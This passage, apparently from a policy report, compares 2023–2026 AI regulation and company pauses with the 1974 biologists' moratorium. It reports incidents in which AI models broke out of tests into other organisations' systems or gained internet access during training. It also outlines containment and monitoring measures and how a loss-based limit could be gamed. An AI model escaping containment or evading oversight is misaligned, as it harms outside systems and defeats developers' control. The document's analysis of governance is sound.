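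The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), three weeks after it gained the power to do so. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This was the first time it had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. It was still gathering information and had not announced a fine or a recall.

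The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Lawmakers designed it mainly for products on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before a model's release. Lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, say this exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The exemption probably would not help a developer whose model was already on sale in Europe, so the Act may cover some incidents and not others.

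The exemption made sense in 2021, when few people expected software to harm outsiders while its developer was still testing it. With recombinant DNA, people assumed from the start that the danger was in the laboratory, and the rules applied there.

European regulators are also short of people. The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National governments had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be its contact for enforcement, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. In November 2026 a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to enforce the rules in full. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check these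 (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### China's faster timetable

China's rules for generative AI took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release and built on earlier regulations. The algorithm rules of March 2022 required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and some companies also had to register their recommendation systems with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, the regulator issued rules for "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video. These took effect in January 2023.

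In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft measures for generative AI. The draft would have required companies to ensure that their training data and models' output were true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could have guaranteed. Under the final version, issued in July and effective from 15 August 2023, companies only had to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Companies whose services could influence public opinion also had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

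China was quicker partly because the regulator, working with other ministries, could issue these rules without a new law. It also wrote separate rules for each kind of product instead of one law for everything, and it called the generative AI measures "interim", which made them easier to revise. David Collingridge recommended a similar approach so that mistakes would be easy to correct, but critics of a Chinese regulator have few ways to point out its mistakes.

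The measures came quickly, but they largely concern what AI systems tell the public rather than frontier risks, and they require output to reflect "core socialist values". They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. A model that broke out of a test before its release would therefore fall outside these measures, and it may also fall outside the European law.

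### Chips and a short-lived executive order

In October 2022, the United States imposed export controls on sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department cited military and national security concerns. The controls apply to the companies that sell chips and do not limit what American developers may build.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing slower versions for China that fell just below the limits, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover those too. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked and then allowed sales of some chips to China. Chinese companies had also been renting computing power from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power, as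 the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

The controls are the longest-lasting American restriction on AI, and the government has repeatedly had to rewrite them as companies found ways around them.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was the first federal attempt to supervise frontier developers. It was long, and the White House text covers subjects as varied as technical testing and discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. Most of it instructed federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes it as applying mainly to government. The main exception required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, to tell the government about it and share the results of their safety tests.

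Biden also relied on promises from AI companies. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to have their models tested before release. Others joined later. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced that Apple had made the commitment too, and that the government had hired more than 200 specialists to work on AI across its agencies.

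President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes the July 2025 plan, which aimed to keep the United States in the lead in AI. The orders issued with the plan sped up the building of data centres and promoted exports of American AI.

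The executive could adopt the 2023 order without Congress and easily withdraw it, as it could the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA. This made both measures easy to lift in response to evidence, but also for other reasons. Unlike the guidelines, the order ended because a new president disagreed with it, not because anyone had shown that the reports it required were unnecessary.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 allows, but does not require, companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, writes that officials reviewed the details with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

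### California and New York

In the United States, only states have passed laws written specifically for frontier AI developers. In August 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people would use them, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

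Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more disclosure. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which included much of what they advised. Since January 2026, the law has required large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

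SB 53 consists mostly of process rules, as Casper and colleagues use the term. It does not prohibit any kind of model. A developer that published a weak safety plan and followed it would probably comply, though outsiders could at least see that the plan was weak.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended law drops that ban and largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

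In both states, a bill that would have restricted what developers could do became a law requiring disclosure. The change made the laws easier to pass and cheaper to follow, but it also means neither state can use them to block the release of a model just because it looks dangerous.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 1977, Congress considered replacing local rules on recombinant DNA with federal ones. The first major proposal to pre-empt state AI rules, by contrast, would have removed them without putting much in their place.

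In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can pressure states but cannot cancel their laws.

Supporters of the moratorium argued that state rules would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that such leads do not last, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If so, a lead measured in months would not justify giving up safety rules permanently. But the figure can also support the moratorium, because a country that is only slightly ahead has less room to slow down before a rival overtakes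 it.

In 2026, proposals to pre-empt state AI laws began to include other measures in exchange. The White House published a policy framework that would pre-empt state laws without creating new regulators. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* lists it as proposed. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and write some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

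Those audits would have gone further than anything in California's law. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

As of early December 2026, no federal law regulated how companies develop frontier AI. Members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI by September, after the Hugging Face incident, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected slow progress. *Dumbfounds us all* (News From The States, 2026) reported that at the end of that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections concerned electricity costs. Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*,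 thinks the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term he prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

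1. Controls inside the company should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as in use. The risks to watch for include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team should check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
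3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord covers training, where the European law is weakest. Its wording on break-ins clearly responded to the summer's incidents, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases. Requiring a board committee also makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them about a problem.

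None of this is a binding rule. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it mentions future laws only as something that may eventually make sense. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Companies also choose their own financial auditors, but the law sets standards for those audits and requires public companies to publish the results. The accord does not call for slower progress either, although several developers had done so that same month.

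Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the new voluntary commitments only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented them as companies accepting responsibility for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes them as making self-regulation the official American response. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had also made the July 2023 commitments. In a little over three years, the federal government had moved from voluntary commitments to a limited reporting duty and back to voluntary commitments. The new commitments are more detailed than those of 2023 about who should check the companies' work.

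### Summits from Bletchley Park onwards

The first global summit on AI safety was held at Bletchley Park, in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain also announced a government institute to test advanced models, and several other countries set up similar bodies. The declaration contained no obligations, but getting China and the United States to agree on a description of the danger was an achievement.

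At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks were to describe which risks the companies considered intolerable and what they would do if a model posed them, much like the if-then commitments that Holden Karnofsky had recommended.

The hosts of the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused more on economic development and spreading the benefits of AI. None of the four summits produced a binding rule.

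American and Chinese officials have also met separately. They held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents, Axios reported that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

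A channel for reporting incidents could be useful even if the United States and China agree on nothing else. Without such a channel, if an American model broke into a Chinese bank during a test, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. But a government can use the channel only if it knows about the incident. In Europe, at least, officials learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the company's announcement.

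The EU hopes the American elections will make a global agreement easier. Uuk reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening to work with the new Congress but expects it to take time. Canada has proposed an international "Technology Stability Board" for AI.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek an agreement he called a "Manchester Compact". According to the prime minister's office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The proposal so far only lists these subjects, and no other country has to accept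 it.

Britain still has no law on frontier AI. A parliamentary committee asked for one in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come first.

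## Have AI developers paused as the biologists did?

AI developers have paused only in part. They have signed several statements about slowing down, and in 2026 two leading companies halted some of their own work for days or weeks. But unlike the biologists in July 1974, competing AI developers have never agreed to stop the same kind of work at the same time.

### Warnings that asked nobody to stop

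Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control eventually. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that a machine might act too quickly for anyone to intervene, so its users should be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described recursive self-improvement. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable one.

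None of them asked for a halt, and there was little to halt. Good wanted the machine built soon, because he thought human survival depended on it.

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, held the first large meeting on the subject in Puerto Rico, with AI researchers from universities and companies. Thousands of people then signed an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund some of it. The signers did not ask anyone to cut back on other work.

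In January 2017 the institute held its next meeting at Asilomar itself. The participants produced 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 per cent of them supported. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that AI systems designed to improve themselves must be subject to "strict safety and control measures".

The biologists had left the same conference centre in 1975 with a list of experiments, the containment each one needed, and three kinds that nobody should do yet. The AI principles deferred no work and did not define the strict measures they called for, and no funding agency was preparing to turn them into rules. Several heads of AI companies signed the principles, but signing required no immediate change in what their companies did.

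### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but declined to release the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news or spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

This restricted publication, like the secrecy over uranium papers in 1940, but OpenAI went on training larger models. Other developers had not agreed to hold anything back, and in August two recent graduates released their own replica of the full model, three months before OpenAI released the original. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. OpenAI could not be sure in February that GPT-2 was harmless, as it now appears to be, and waiting nine months had few drawbacks.

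### The letter asking for six months

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. The first signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

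No major developer agreed to pause. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so OpenAI may have come close to doing what the letter asked without agreeing to it. Google said in May it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks the pause would have been a mistake (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He writes that the question was always what people would do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

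That is a reasonable objection if the purpose of a pause is technical research. But the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also meant to give developers time to agree on shared safety rules and governments time to set up regulators. Neither task required a more capable model. The biologists spent much of their seven months on similar work.

The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a second statement on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. The statement proposed no action, which probably explains why the heads of three rival companies could agree on it, though none of them had accepted a pause two months earlier.

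### Promises to pause, and their revision

In September 2023 the leading companies began writing safety policies that included a kind of conditional pause. Anthropic published the first. It defined safety levels modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, which are themselves closely related to the P1 to P4 levels of 1976. If a model's abilities reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models until they were. OpenAI followed that December with a rule against further developing any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its policy in May 2024.

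These if-then commitments had some effect. For example, they led several companies to add safeguards against biological weapons misuse to new models in 2025. But no company is known to have stopped training under one of these policies, and the promises weakened over time. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

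In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The company left in place promises to publish its safety plans and risk assessments.

Kaplan's argument may well be right, but competitors already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment of this kind matters mainly when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached. The biologists' restraint was easier to sustain partly because their review was only seven months away, whereas Anthropic's promise had no end date and had to last through every change in the company's circumstances.

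### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

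Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement as companies. The total later reached 1,171. The signers included Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior people at Google.

The statement called for the means to slow down later, such as ways to check what other companies and countries are doing, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like the companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

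In 1974, eleven scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments and asked the NIH to start work on rules. In 2026, more than a thousand people asked a government to help make a pause in AI development possible. Their statement had more signers who were building the technology than any earlier AI statement. Several signers ran companies or research departments and could have halted at least some work on their own authority, but they were not seeking a brief halt at one company.

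### The endorsements of 12 September

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by incidents that summer in which models broke into other organisations' systems. He feared that a more capable but equally badly behaved group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

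He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
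3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, in ways that each side can verify.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought that slowing down enough to gain even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the next nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, although he had not joined the industry's other recent calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

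The agreement on direction left many details open. Altman said progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He did not say how much slower. Like Anthropic before it, OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, so the endorsements produced at least one specific commitment.

### Who objected?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reports, even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) says that Jensen Huang of Nvidia also disagreed. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

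David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was an election-season stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by the companies to shape the rules to suit themselves.

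Amodei had already conceded part of the first point when he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Sacks's challenge was fair, too. A company that asks for a law requiring everyone to slow down may be sincere, or it may expect the law to hurt its rivals more. It would be more believable if it slowed down somewhat first.

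*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed calls for regulation, and Parekh writes that Washington called the September campaign a hoax. Little more than two weeks later, Trump signed the White House Accord with six companies, but it included no request to slow down. Some politicians wanted to go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

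### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the late summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score (Axios, August 2026).

In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described what had changed since. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually test whether the barriers hold. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review, with a written argument that the model is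 safe, before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

OpenAI's halt resembled the biologists' pause in that the company stopped, improved its containment and then resumed, much as the 1974 letter had envisaged. But it came after the problem had occurred, lasted eleven days and applied to one company. Its timing was closer to that of the influenza researchers' pause of 2012, which came after the most disputed experiments.

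Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the company gave up by pausing. Eleven days without training the best models is a bigger sacrifice if the computers stand idle than if the company can use them for something else.

### A six-week delay and a speed limit

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next models in November 2026, but on the 30th it announced that it would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

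Anthropic wanted the time to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

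The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers will not use the model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security work. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment.

In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be moving on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the company was making other sacrifices too, such as reassigning researchers. A third thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. The first reader's doubt is reasonable, since only Anthropic knows what its schedule would otherwise have been. The reassignments are probably better evidence of a sacrifice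 than the delay, because they take people away from making models more capable.

Anthropic's progress had not slowed before then. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before.

Amodei asked Congress to put five requirements into law for companies at or near the frontier:

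- **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing** by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators** with access like that of employees.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement**, in the form of a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve the next one.
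- **Capability thresholds** that block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

Parekh reports that the legal waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's own 14 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would let it use its newest model for research during 76 of those days. It could never do so with a 90-day wait, because the next model would arrive as the wait ended. Researchers could still make progress using the previous model.

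Constantin notes that, one day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's gains. Hassabis had endorsed pacing in September, but his company and Anthropic evidently did not yet share a rule on using AI to improve AI.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further on frontier AI, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company encourages others to race by racing to stay in front.

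### What pretraining loss measures

Any agreement to slow down needs a way to measure a developer's progress. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing such an agreement partly on pretraining loss.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers measure its loss on text it has not seen before. They record the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, then average −ln *p* over all the tokens, so the loss falls as the predictions improve. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40 per cent would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50 per cent the loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.69 the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

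In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He published OpenAI's measurements for its models since GPT-3.5, although this revealed the company's progress to competitors. The test text came from OpenAI's own computer code.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one.

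Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects existing checks on models' behaviour to become less reliable. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the systems that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits could follow.

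This is an if-then commitment that several companies would share. It has an advantage over thresholds based on computing power, such as those in the EU AI Act and President Biden's order, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's reporting rule would not have covered those models if it had still been in force.

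Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the sudden change in the trend might be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test text was small.

### Why Kaplan thinks loss is not enough

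In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve too. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

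He used OpenAI's own models to make the point. Faisal reports the scores below from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

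A limit could also change what developers do. Kaplan worries that companies might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and spend the waiting time finding better training methods to use later, according to the summary in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

Faisal slightly overstates Kaplan's position by presenting him as saying that the brake would not work. Kaplan writes that a complete system would need three further measures: a capability score taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the figures.

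The models in the table date from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved and most of its progress came from later stages. They show clearly that capabilities can rise while loss stays flat, but not that a limit on loss would be useless in late 2026, when loss was falling fast. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reach roughly this conclusion in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think that a limit would help but that other proposals would do more, and they find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

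Pachocki acknowledges that comparing companies is also difficult. Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with the values of −ln *p* adding up to 12 for each. If one divides the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second looks much more advanced. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. The problem seems fixable, since researchers could average over characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of test text.

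Cheating may be harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter. An auditor would catch this obvious trick, but a company might find a subtler one. It might also change its training method for honest reasons and make the loss meaningless. Pachocki did not say who would judge such cases.

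Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could keep discovering better methods during a pause and use them all when it ended, or that someone could steal the methods in the meantime. The group would still accept the limit, because extra time now is useful even if developers later make up some of the lost progress, and because companies could improve a weak standard once they had one.

### How close has any of this come to 1974?

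The table compares the AI proposals and pauses that would actually stop some work with the biologists' moratorium.

| Measure | What stops | Until when | Who observed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 letter | Two listed types of experiment | Until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them | Everyone, as far as anyone knows |
| March 2023 letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No major developer agreed |
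| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluating its most capable models | 1 October | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining its next models | January 2027 at the earliest | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Anthropic, as an experiment |
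| Pachocki's proposal | Training past an agreed limit | A milestone in monitoring AI | Nobody yet |

The 1974 letter defined the work clearly enough for a biologist to tell whether a planned experiment was covered. The 2023 letter was less clear because it did not say how to measure whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4, and a developer might not have known until training was finished. The company pauses avoid this problem because each company decides what its own pause covers, but this also lets a company choose a definition that suits it.

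The AI proposals sometimes look more precise about duration than the biologists' pause, on which they are modeled. The biologists set no end date, only a condition and a conference at which to review it. Pachocki's proposal comes closest to this because it ties the end of the restriction to better safeguards, but developers have not yet agreed on the limit or the milestone for lifting it. Anthropic's delay also depends on progress in safety, which Anthropic alone judges.

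The AI pauses differed most from the biologists' in who took part. Berg's committee addressed its appeal to scientists throughout the world, and no breach ever came to light. In 2026 each company that stopped did so alone and could restart whenever it chose. OpenAI stopped training in September and Anthropic delayed its next models in November, but each company's rivals, including the other, were free to continue. The pauses still partly answer Sacks's challenge, because both companies accepted some delay before any law required it.

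## Why was a pause easier to hold in biology than in AI?

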